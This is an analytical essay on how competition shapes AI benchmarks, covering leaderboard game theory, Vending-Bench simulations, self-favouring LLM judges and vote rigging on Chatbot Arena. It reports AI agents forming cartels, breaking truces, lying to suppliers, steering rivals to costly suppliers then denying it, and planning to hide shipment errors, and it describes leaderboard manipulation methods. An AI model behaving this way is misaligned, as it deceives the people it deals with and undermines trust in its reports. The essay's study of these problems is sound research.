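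Some of this preparation brings little benefit outside the test. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined models that other developers had tuned for SWE-bench, the coding test from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Nearly half the tasks in its standard version come from one software project, Django. They wrote new tasks from Django, such as completing a half-written function or repairing a broken one, and the tuned models did little or no better on them than the models they were built from. However, the tuned models had learned to work as agents, and most of the new tests didn't allow them to work that way.

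Preparing for a benchmark can make a model worse at its job. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that many of the top-scoring speech recognition models on two public benchmarks tend to reproduce the official transcript even when the audio contradicts it.

Selection on absolute scores would also favour this kind of training, since it raises the score. With rank-based rewards, the benefit depends on how close the nearest rival is, so an extra half point may bring a developer nothing or the whole prize.

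### A competition that never settles

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this competition as a game. Each developer has a model whose ability the other developers know but the benchmark's organisers do not. Developers choose how much effort to put into training for the test, and this effort raises their model's score but not its ability. Each developer's payoff is a reward that depends only on rank, minus the cost of the effort.

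Suppose A would score 80 and B 79 without special training. Each extra point costs either developer 2, and the prizes are 10 for first place and 4 for second. B can overtake A for a little over 2 and gain 6, so it does. A then retakes the lead, and the two keep overtaking each other until they reach 82 points. By then B has spent 6, the full difference between the prizes, so it would do better to spend nothing. But then A needs no special training either, because 80 already beats 79. And if A spends nothing, B can again take first place for a little over 2. Whatever the two developers choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

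The general proof works the same way. In any stable outcome, stronger models must rank higher, because they can match a weaker model's score with less effort. The developer in last place then gains nothing from its effort and should stop. Once it does, the developer above it can stop too, and so on up the ranking, so the only possible stable outcome is that no developer trains for the test. But that outcome is not stable if any developer can overtake the model just above its own with less effort than the extra reward is worth.

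Chen and colleagues state in their abstract that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium, but their theorem depends on overtaking earning more than it costs at some rank. If it costs at least as much as it earns at every rank, nobody trains for the test and the ranking is correct. The condition is easiest to meet when scores are close together, as they are on very hard tests and on tests that the leading models have nearly mastered, where measurement noise alone can also reorder the models. The theorem also covers only developers who choose a definite amount of effort, so it does not rule out an equilibrium in which they choose at random.

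The instability comes from the sudden jump in reward between one rank and the next. If a sponsor instead paid A and B 1 for each point, neither would buy points at 2 each, and the outcome would be stable. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies developers who maximise their average chance of beating each rival, which rises smoothly as a model improves. It proves that a stable outcome exists if the returns on further investment diminish quickly enough. However, investment in that study improves real capabilities, so its result is not directly comparable to the case of A and B.

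### Giving every model the same preparation

Since organisers can't control what a high rank is worth, Chen and colleagues suggest changing the test instead. Under "tune-before-test", organisers give every model the same extra training on material like the test before they score the models. The gains from such training shrink sharply as it continues, so a developer who has secretly prepared a model loses most of the advantage. Overtaking a rival through further preparation also takes much more effort.

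Researchers measured how much extra training one model would need to change the ranking of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on Winogrande, a test in which the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, using eight examples per step. With no shared tuning, 18 further steps on one of the models were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, it would have taken at least 384,668 further steps.

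The second figure is an extrapolation. The researchers trained the models for only 3,000 steps and fitted a curve to each one's results:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = α + β ln(1 + e)

Here s is the model's score, rescaled so that its lowest level is 0 and its highest is 1, e is the number of steps, α is the model's starting point and β is how quickly it learns. Because the formula uses the logarithm of e, a model has to multiply its training steps to make up a fixed distance. If two models had the same β and the same lowest and highest levels, a gap of 18 steps would grow to 18 × 3,001, or about 54,000, after 3,000 shared steps. The estimate is higher partly because the larger models also learned faster. It assumes the curves stay accurate for more than a hundred times as many steps as anyone ran, so the exact number is unreliable, though the direction is clear.

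Organisers might need far less tuning than this. Chen and colleagues estimate that if moving up a rank were worth 1,000 tuning steps, about four shared steps would remove the incentive to overtake.

The case study makes overtaking look harder than it would be on a real leaderboard, where the top models are much closer in ability than the study's five models, which differ widely in size. The theory also assumes that developers know their rivals' abilities, choose their effort only once and receive scores free of chance variation. Tuning takes computing power, and organisers can do it only if they can train the models, which many companies keep private. It also changes what the test measures, from a model's performance as released to its performance after some practice.

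The evidence that tuning makes rankings more consistent is stronger. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same method under another name to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Tuning increased how often two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order from about 76% to about 88% on average. None of these models had more than 14 billion parameters.

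However, Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16% depending on which examples they used to tune it. They therefore had each model practise on the test questions. They supplied only one answer and treated the model's own most common answer as correct for each of the other questions. This practice removed nearly all of the 27-point average lead that several versions of a mathematics model had held over the original. A version trained on the output of a stronger model kept its advantage, so equal preparation doesn't remove every difference between models.

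### Is overtaking a kind of harm?

Chen and colleagues point out that when one model rises in a ranking, another has to fall. If harm means any action that leaves someone else worse off, then overtaking a rival is harm, but so is every improvement to a leading product. That definition doesn't separate sabotage from ordinary competition.

Replacing the rival with a fixed pass mark shows whether a strategy depends on harming the rival. Suppose model B has 75 points and needs to beat model A's 80. If 80 were a pass mark instead, B would still gain by improving to 84, so its success doesn't depend on anything bad happening to A. Sabotage would be pointless, because there would be no rival to sabotage. Selection that favours overtaking therefore gives models no reason to value a rival's loss. Neither does selection that favours gambling, because gambling works equally well against a pass mark.

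Training for the test is harder to excuse. If B reaches 84 through narrow preparation, A loses its grant to a model that hasn't improved. A's score is still accurate, and B has done nothing to A's answers, but the sponsor has paid for an improvement that doesn't exist. B's developer has misled the sponsor and B's future users, and A's developer loses out because of their mistake, which can be unfair to A without being sabotage.

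Such contests can also be wasteful. When A and B reach 82 points in the example, they have together spent 10 competing for prizes that total 14, and A is still ahead. As in the Cournot market, competitors can use up most of what they are competing for, but here neither has lowered the other's score.

Rank rewards, unlike payment per point, still give B's developer an interest in A's failure. B, at 75 points, takes first place if it gains more than 5 points or A loses more than 5, and the sponsor's grant is the same either way. If improving B is expensive, its developer has a reason to look for a way to lower A's score outside the test run.

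## Who could do the harm: the model under test or the company behind it

B's developer has more ways to harm a rival than B does. The developer can lobby the sponsor, choose which results to publish, or test A carelessly and publish a poor score for it. B can do only what the test allows, which on a fixed test is answering questions. A channel for harm is model-level if the model uses it while being tested or selected, and developer-level if the company or team uses it outside the model's own test run.

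The distinction matters because a model that wins by harming others may carry that tendency into every later use, including uses its developer never thought of. When a company competes unfairly, customers, journalists and courts at least have some experience of dealing with it.

### Sorting the channels

Three questions help to place a channel: who acts, at which of the five stages of a benchmark result they act, and what a success would reinforce. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, so that behaviour that earned a reward becomes more likely. Selection among finished models has a similar effect, because developers keep the weights that produced the winning behaviour. But if a marketing team gets good headlines by printing an unflattering score for a rival, that success reinforces the team's behaviour, not the model's.

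Suppose B's developer has two versions of B, scoring 75 and 74, and its marketing team takes 6 points off A's published score. With three models in the ranking, each version's score relative to the average of its two rivals rises by 3 points. The developer still prefers the version that scores 75, so the team's behaviour doesn't affect which version the developer keeps. It can matter between companies, because a ruthless company may grow at the expense of an honest one and spread its models, whether or not they are spiteful.

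| Channel | Who acts | Stage | What success reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading a rival in a shared test | The model | Running the test | The model's weights |
| Marking down a rival's answers | The model, as judge | Scoring | The weights, if the marks affect which judge survives |
| Planting text for a rival to train on | The developer | Training | Company habits |
| Manipulating votes on a leaderboard | The developer | Scoring | Company habits |
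| Testing a rival at weak settings | The developer | Running the test | Company habits |
| Refusing access or forbidding publication | The developer | Running the test or publishing | Company habits |
| Disputing a rival's eligibility for a prize | The developer | Acting on the result | Company habits |

The last column assumes that people do the developer's work and that someone uses the results to train or select models. The second assumption is often false. An outside evaluator who runs a test once and publishes the scores doesn't change any model's weights, although developers may act on the scores afterwards.

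### The same business, alone and among rivals

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, offers one simulation in two forms, and only one of them lets the model under test harm its rivals. In the other, which Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page describes, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has a simulated year to make money. It searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with complaints. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, and deliveries can arrive late. The location charges $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

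A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but models are scored as separately as on a multiple-choice exam. Each has its own simulated city, and nothing it does there affects another model's run. Models also have plenty of room to earn more without harming a competitor. The best average balance in September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's $15,515, while according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

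In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade, agree on prices or undercut each other. Each still has its own balance as its score, but that balance now depends on what the others do. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models in both forms, six solo runs for each model and four Arena games among the three:

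| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Together, the three models earned about 22% less when they shared the Arena than when each ran alone. Grok and Opus also swapped ranks, though by only $164 over four games, which could easily be chance. Ordinary competition can explain most of the loss, because machines at the same location compete for customers and models that undercut each other earn less on every can. In this respect the Arena behaves like the Cournot market.

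### What models did with the open channel

The runs that drew the most attention, in July 2026, involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as price floors or dividing up the products. Andon Labs found that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games.

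Models could report misconduct to simulated management, but every report received the same automatic reply and led to no action. Opus 5 also ignored most requests for refunds. It paid customers $8.54 over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

Press coverage has confused the solo and competitive forms of the test. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 set its record average of $11,182 in the competitive simulation, but Andon Labs lists that figure ($11,181.87) on its solo leaderboard. The truces, cartels and refund totals come from the competitive version, the Arena. Confusing the two makes the record look like a reward for mistreating rivals, though Opus 5 had no rivals in the solo test. In the Arena, it lost to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had earned $9,619 alone. The gap between their solo results was smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's average, which was about $2,100.

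The number of broken truces also depends on how many truces a model enters. A model that never negotiates can't break an agreement, however ruthless it is otherwise, so the counts of 11 and 2 are a poor measure of how trustworthy the two models are. They do show that a model may use such a channel repeatedly once it has one.

Earlier Claude models had done things closer to sabotage. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes Arena games in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied doing so several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it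 for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Arena games against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion.

A model taking a fixed test can't send a competitor to an expensive supplier. Suppose a model does this in an Arena with three models, and its bad advice raises one competitor's expenses by $500 over the year. The adviser's two competitors then finish with $250 less on average, and the adviser only had to send an email.

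### Profit is enough to explain it

None of this shows that the models wanted their competitors to fail. A cartel helps competitors at the customers' expense, so a model that valued a rival's loss as an end in itself would have a reason to stay out of one.

Breaking a truce hurts the other side, but it can also be the most profitable choice. In the Barcelona market from the Cournot experiment, two firms that each produce 15 units earn 1,946 points apiece. If Firm 1 breaks the arrangement and produces 20, by the same formula it earns 2,146 points and Firm 2 earns 1,646. A firm that cares only about its own profit would do this. Only producing more than 23 units would be a sign of spite, because each extra unit would then lower Firm 1's own profit as well. The equivalent in the Arena would be a model that kept cutting its prices after the cuts had begun to shrink its own balance, and the published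 accounts of these games describe no such behavior.

Bad advice about suppliers is harder to interpret. If it raises a competitor's costs, the competitor may have to raise its prices, and its customers may then buy from the adviser's machine instead. The motive could again be profit, in which case Patel and colleagues would call the advice selfish.

The models' instructions also matter. The solo instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and Andon Labs describes scoring in the Arena as individual. According to TechRepublic, however, the models in the July games had to make more money than the others. A model judged on its own balance gains from a competitor's loss only if that loss brings in customers. A model that has to make more money than the others gains from any competitor's loss, so attacking a competitor is doing what it was asked. To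 test whether the instructions make the difference, an evaluator could run the same models under both and give them a chance to destroy some of a competitor's money at a small loss to themselves.

Deception doesn't depend on having competitors either. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. By that standard, all three September models lied to suppliers, and several of the published examples come from solo runs. In one run, Opus 5.5 had paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for.

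Lying about the soda saved Opus 5.5 up to 35 cents a can, which raised its score. In the notation used earlier, d is zero because no rival lost anything, but −c has become a gain. Separate scoring therefore removes the reward for harming other contestants, but not the reward for cheating everyone else in the simulation. Someone who selected models on their solo balances could end up favouring dishonest negotiators.

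It is unclear whether they would. Among Claude models, dishonesty and higher balances have tended to go together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier versions and showed none of their deception and power-seeking, but also earned less. In September 2026 it was not in the top ten on the solo leaderboard, where tenth place was $7,343, while Opus 4.7 had $10,937. Andon Labs counted about thirty times when Opus 5.5 thought about colluding, and it decided against it each time. Its solo balance was almost $2,000 lower than Opus 5's, but refusing cartels can't have caused that difference, since a model running alone has nobody to collude with.

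The pattern doesn't hold across companies. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance of any model, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Some misconduct also earns very little. Refusing refunds saved Opus 5 roughly $108 per Arena game compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, about 1% of what either model earns alone. Each model had five or six runs, and the models differ in much besides honesty, so these figures can't establish how strongly the test rewards deception.

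### Models that mark other models

A model can also affect a rival's score without sharing a market with it, if the evaluators ask it to grade the rival's answers. A program can check the letter of a multiple-choice answer, but it can't easily judge an essay or a summary, and human graders are slow and expensive. Many evaluators therefore use a language model as the judge. If that model or a related one is also in the ranking, the benchmark no longer fully isolates the competitors from each other.

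Suppose five models grade one another, and each model's score is the average of the marks it gets from the other four. If one judge marks all its rivals down by 4 points, each rival's average falls by 1 point. The judge's own score stays the same, so it gains 1 point relative to each rival. It gives up nothing to do this, whereas most attacks in the Arena require some sacrifice. If a single model grades everyone, including itself, marking its rivals down by 4 points gains it the full 4 points relative to each of them.

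Researchers have looked for such favouritism since models first became judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. The researchers did not conclude that the bias was real, because GPT-3.5 did not favour itself and the judges also favoured some other models.

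Panickssery, Bowman and Feng looked for a mechanism a year later in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They asked models to distinguish their own news summaries from those written by other models and people, and separately to rate the summaries. They then trained some of the models to get better or worse at recognising their own work. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

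A model may not need to recognise its own text to favour it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri) found that LLM judges give higher marks to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so it can favour that text without any notion of "self".

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answer was right. Much of the self-preference of strong models was justified. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly where the judge's own answer was wrong, and in those cases stronger models were more biased towards themselves. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

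Keeping the judge out of the ranking, much like Oesterheld's remedy for peer review, is not enough to make it neutral, because it may still favour other models from its own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers, using a statistical method that allows for real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher marks to their own answers and to those of other models from the same family. Organisers who want a neutral judge therefore need one from a company with no entrant in the ranking, or several judges from different companies.

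This favouritism resembles the strict biological form of spite more than anything in the Arena does. A judge outside the ranking gains nothing by marking down unrelated models, but doing so moves models related to it up. The resemblance is only in the effect. The studies measure which answers get higher marks, and a preference for familiar prose would produce the same results as loyalty to a company.

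Selection could still strengthen the bias. If a developer uses a model from its own family to grade candidates for the next version, candidates that write like the judge will do well, and one of them may become the next judge. This process doesn't require hostility to other companies' models, but the new judge would mark their answers down somewhat more than the old one did.

### Comparison tables

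A developer can make a rival look worse without changing any model. Companies usually release a model with a table comparing its scores with those of competitors, and they choose the tests, the rivals, and the settings for each model. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond suggest that settings alone can change a score by 10 points.

Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 is a well-documented case of unequal settings. Its headline comparison on MMLU gave Gemini 90.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4 86.4%. Gemini had reasoned through each question up to 32 times, with the final answer depending on how far the attempts agreed. GPT-4's figure came from OpenAI's own earlier report and a simpler method, in which the model sees five worked examples and answers once. Google's technical report had results for both models under both methods:

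| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Reasoning, 32 attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% |

When both models are tested with the same method, each wins under one of the two methods, by about 2.7 points. Google's headline comparison paired Gemini's better result with GPT-4's worse one, for a lead of 3.6 points. Google had a case for showing its model's best result, and it labelled the methods in the table, where a careful reader could see the difference, but few readers of a launch announcement check the labels.

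OpenAI changed the figures in its September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra several times after posting it, according to *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化*, an article by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) that draws on reporting by *Fortune*. Some changes improved Astra's results, and some lowered those of Anthropic's models. In the 2:23 p.m. version, Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, was 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m. it was 2%, and four other figures had also changed.

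OpenAI said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the testing software and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. An engineer at Snorkel AI, which works on evaluation, told reporters that changes in the last hours before a launch are not unusual. Neither statement is evidence that OpenAI tested Anthropic's models unfairly, but the episode illustrates how much discretion a company has when it tests its rivals' models itself. If every result has a plausible range of several points, a company can report the top of the range for its own model and the bottom for a competitor's without inventing any numbers.

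A developer can also gain an advantage without changing its rivals' scores, by running its own model with better software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, with special software that rival developers could not use. It scored 62.7% with the test's standard software. Both scores may be accurate, but only the second is comparable with a rival's score on the standard software.

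If model B's developer tests model A at weak settings and publishes a comparison table giving it 70, A's score in an independent test is still 80, so the table doesn't break the separation of scores in the way the Arena does. But A now has two published scores, and the harm depends on which one the sponsor reads. Independent evaluators who run every model under the same settings can undo most of the damage, provided people look at their results before spending the money.

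### Access and publication

An independent evaluator can test most leading models only if the developer allows it, because the models run on the developer's computers and outsiders reach them through a paid connection that the developer can cut off. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models in areas such as coding and writing, and Anthropic accused it of breaking terms of service that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

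Even in this dispute, the company that cut off its rival made an exception for benchmarks. It had good reason to, because a model with no scores looks suspicious and a company with a strong model wants people to measure it. Refusing access mainly protects a weak model from an embarrassing comparison. It can hurt a rival indirectly, since a developer that can't study the leading model may take longer to find its own model's weaknesses. But refusing access doesn't lower any score the rival already has.

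The best-known restriction on publishing benchmarks is in Oracle's database licences, which have long forbidden customers to publish such results without the company's permission. Programmers call this a "DeWitt clause", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin whose tests in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing badly. Such a clause hides a company's low scores. Its competitors keep their own scores but lose the chance to show that they are better. This reduces their reward and, where a published ranking leaves Oracle out, denies them a rank they would have gained.

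A language model takes no part in these company decisions. For example, when a company's lawyers write a restrictive licence, it protects the company's model equally well whether that model is spiteful or harmless.

### Hendrycks and selection after the test

Models continue to compete after they pass a benchmark. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI agents with selfish traits. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and some variants spreading more than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that nobody uses.

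Hendrycks calls an agent "selfish" if it furthers its own spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. A business that wants to save money will hand more decisions to its AI agents, and it will tend to keep the agents that earn the most. If agents can earn more by deceiving people or making themselves hard to replace, agents that do so will become more common, even if no one asked for deception. He adds that the mechanisms that made many animals cooperative, such as kinship and repeated dealings between equals, may not apply between AI systems and people.

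His argument concerns deployment, which separate scoring doesn't affect. A shop owner might choose between two agents with the same score on GPQA Diamond, one of which sends competing shops' agents to bad suppliers. After a few months of trading, the owner sees a difference, but only that one makes more money. A fixed test at the start removes one occasion for selecting harmful behaviour, but trading in the market creates others.

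The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* that this process is closer to domestication than to natural selection. People bred dogs to be docile, and AI developers and their customers can likewise choose obedient and harmless systems, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich think selection would favour selfish traits if AI systems went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

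The evidence from Vending-Bench is mixed. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game in July, while its successor, Opus 5.5, joined none in September and earned less in the solo test. Anthropic evidently doesn't keep whichever model makes the most simulated money. But the tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped in May came back in Fable 5 in June. People can select models only for behavior they notice, and Andon Labs found most of this misconduct by reading the models' emails and private reasoning, which an ordinary shop owner is unlikely to do.

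The disagreement is mainly about how much human judgement stands between a model's behaviour and its survival, which also determines how long the division into two levels holds. The developer-level rows of the table assume that people run the comparisons and write the announcements. Suppose a developer instead has an AI agent prepare the comparison table for a launch. The agent has to run a rival's model, and it chooses the prompt, the time limit and which of several runs to report. If the developer rewards the agent for tables that make the company look good, and trains on those rewards, an agent that happens to choose weak settings for rivals will learn to do so again, and what used to be a company habit will be in the model's weights.

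The agent can do this without ill will and may never appear in the ranking itself. But when developers choose the next agent by how well the last one did such work, the work becomes a test in which harming a rival is possible and rewarded. A habit can also persist in an agent's notes without any training. In the vending simulation, Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments by mistake and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding them. Such notes can guide an agent's later decisions, and other agents may work from them too.

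How likely this is depends on the agents. Anthropic judged its Mythos 5 model better behaved than other developers' models, but found that it still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. Such an agent could damage a comparison even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. Developers can avoid the worst incentive by rewarding the agent for accuracy. For instance, they can check its figures for a rival against an outside evaluator's and penalize errors in either direction.

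## Voting leaderboards, where one model's rating depends on the others

Some leaderboards rate models by votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A program then turns all the votes into a rating for each model. Because votes only compare models, the program has to work out the ratings together. Each model therefore has a coupled rating, meaning that votes on other models can change it even when the model's own answers stay the same.

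The best-known leaderboard of this kind, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. The company that runs it was called LMArena until January 2026, when it changed its name to Arena. It has no connection with Vending-Bench Arena.

### From votes to ratings

Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. Most public models are about equally likely to appear in a "battle" (Arena's term for a comparison), though new and leading models can appear more often.

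Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that also takes the strength of the opponents into account:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Models with equal ratings each win half the time, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%. A program finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The 10 and the 400 in the formula come from the Elo system for rating chess players, so people often call the results Elo points.

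The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the organisers have to fix one rating themselves. Chatbot Arena held an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rated the others relative to it, as Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

### Twenty votes that move a model they never mention

Suppose A has won 60 of its 100 battles against B. The formula puts A ahead by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70.4 points. B has also won 60 of 100 battles against C, so B leads C by another 70.4 points. A and C have never met, but their ratings are about 141 points apart, which implies that A would beat C 69% of the time.

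Then 20 more people compare B with C, and all vote for C. B and C now have 60 wins each, so the gap between them disappears and A's lead over C falls to about 70 points. If the organisers hold C's rating fixed, A's published rating drops by 70 points even though A has played no new battles.

The same votes can change the ranking. Suppose a fourth model, D, has met only C and has won 64 of 100 battles, which puts it 100 points above C:

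| | Before the 20 votes | After the 20 votes |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead over C | 141 | 70 |
| D's lead over C | 100 | 100 |
| First place | A, by 41 points | D, by 30 points |

If the votes are honest, A's lower rating is a correction, because B turned out to be no better than C and so A's wins against B were less impressive than they looked. But if D's supporters cast the votes to put D in first place, they have harmed A without voting in any of its battles.

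The effect is weaker when the two models have been compared directly. If A had also won 69 of 100 battles against C, the same 20 votes would have left A about 113 points ahead of C instead of 70.

### Rigging the vote

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, measured how far dishonest votes could move a model's ranking. They warned Chatbot Arena about the problem in September 2024. They ran their experiments on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes to avoid disturbing the real leaderboard.

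Min and colleagues simulated vote rigging on Chatbot Arena, which had more than 190 models, so any one of them appeared in only about 1% of battles. An attacker who rigged only those battles would waste nearly all their votes. With 20,000 new votes, this strategy raised a model by about four places on average. When the attacker also rigged battles between other models, the same number of votes raised it by about ten. Even if the model never appeared in a new battle, it rose five or six places. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred rigged votes can be enough to improve a model's rank.

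These attackers knew which models had written the answers. When half the battles stayed anonymous, the gain fell to between four and six places. The models in the main experiments also started at about 92nd out of 129 on average, so the results are weaker evidence about the top of the table. Min and colleagues note that rigged votes can also lower a chosen model's rank, although their experiments focused on raising one. In the earlier notation, such an attack lowers a rival's score by d points, while c, the loss to the attacker's own model, can be zero.

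They tested three defences:

- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from one simple form of rigging.
- A statistical test for users whose votes looked unusual caught some attackers, but missed most of those who mixed in enough ordinary votes.
- Discarding votes that the existing ratings made unlikely reduced the best attacks from about ten places to six or seven.

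Discarding unlikely votes also throws away honest upsets, which could keep an underrated model from rising.

### Adding models instead of votes

A developer can also change the ranking by entering another model. Suppose 100 voters compare A and B, and 55 prefer B. Then a developer enters C. The 45 voters who prefer A all place C between A and B, and the 55 who prefer B place C last. If every voter compares every pair, A wins 145 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 110 and C wins 45. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ratings rank models by their number of wins, so A moves into first place even though voters still prefer B to A by 55 to 45.

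*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, a voting system in which a candidate earns a point for every candidate a voter ranks below it. Bradley–Terry ratings implicitly follow the same rule. Kiribati uses the Borda count in some elections, and political scientists have documented people there nominating extra candidates for tactical reasons.

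In a public set of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever model would help a chosen target most. One target rose 15 places, though gains of one to seven were more typical. They could also raise a model's rank by adding battles on questions that suited it. Extra battles in Hungarian, for example, moved Reka Core from 33rd to 18th. Combining the two methods moved one model up 45 places. Choosing questions is particularly hard to police because every vote can be honest.

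The text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, and the number of rigged votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. Moving a model two or three places took under 2% of the votes in the smaller set, and 2% of 5 million is 100,000, far more than the few hundred votes in Min and colleagues' study. Part of the difference may come from the models the researchers chose, since a model just below a tight cluster can pass several others with a small rating gain.

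Fleisig and colleagues also tried giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. With this weighting, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Developers can also enter copies of their own model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this can benefit the developer even when every vote is honest, mainly because each copy gets another chance at a lucky score. A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, so those models win less often if the copy is strong and more often if it is weak. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect on rivals is small and shrinks as the number of votes per pair of models grows.

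Luck matters because the leading models' ratings are so close. When the paper was written, the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which the rating formula converts to a 56-point gap.

Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models before the votes come in. If the votes put any of those models in a different order, the organisers give the models affected the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer ranks its original model above a copy, and the copy gets lucky and scores 20 points higher. Both then receive the original's score, so the developer gains nothing from the copy.

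### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-known criticism of Chatbot Arena is about how its organisers treated the companies on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million battles and 243 models. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before launching Llama 4, and that developers could choose which result to publish. According to the abstract of the paper's final version, one provider tested 27 variants and then made one model public in second place.

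Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names to see how much luck could contribute to a rating. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

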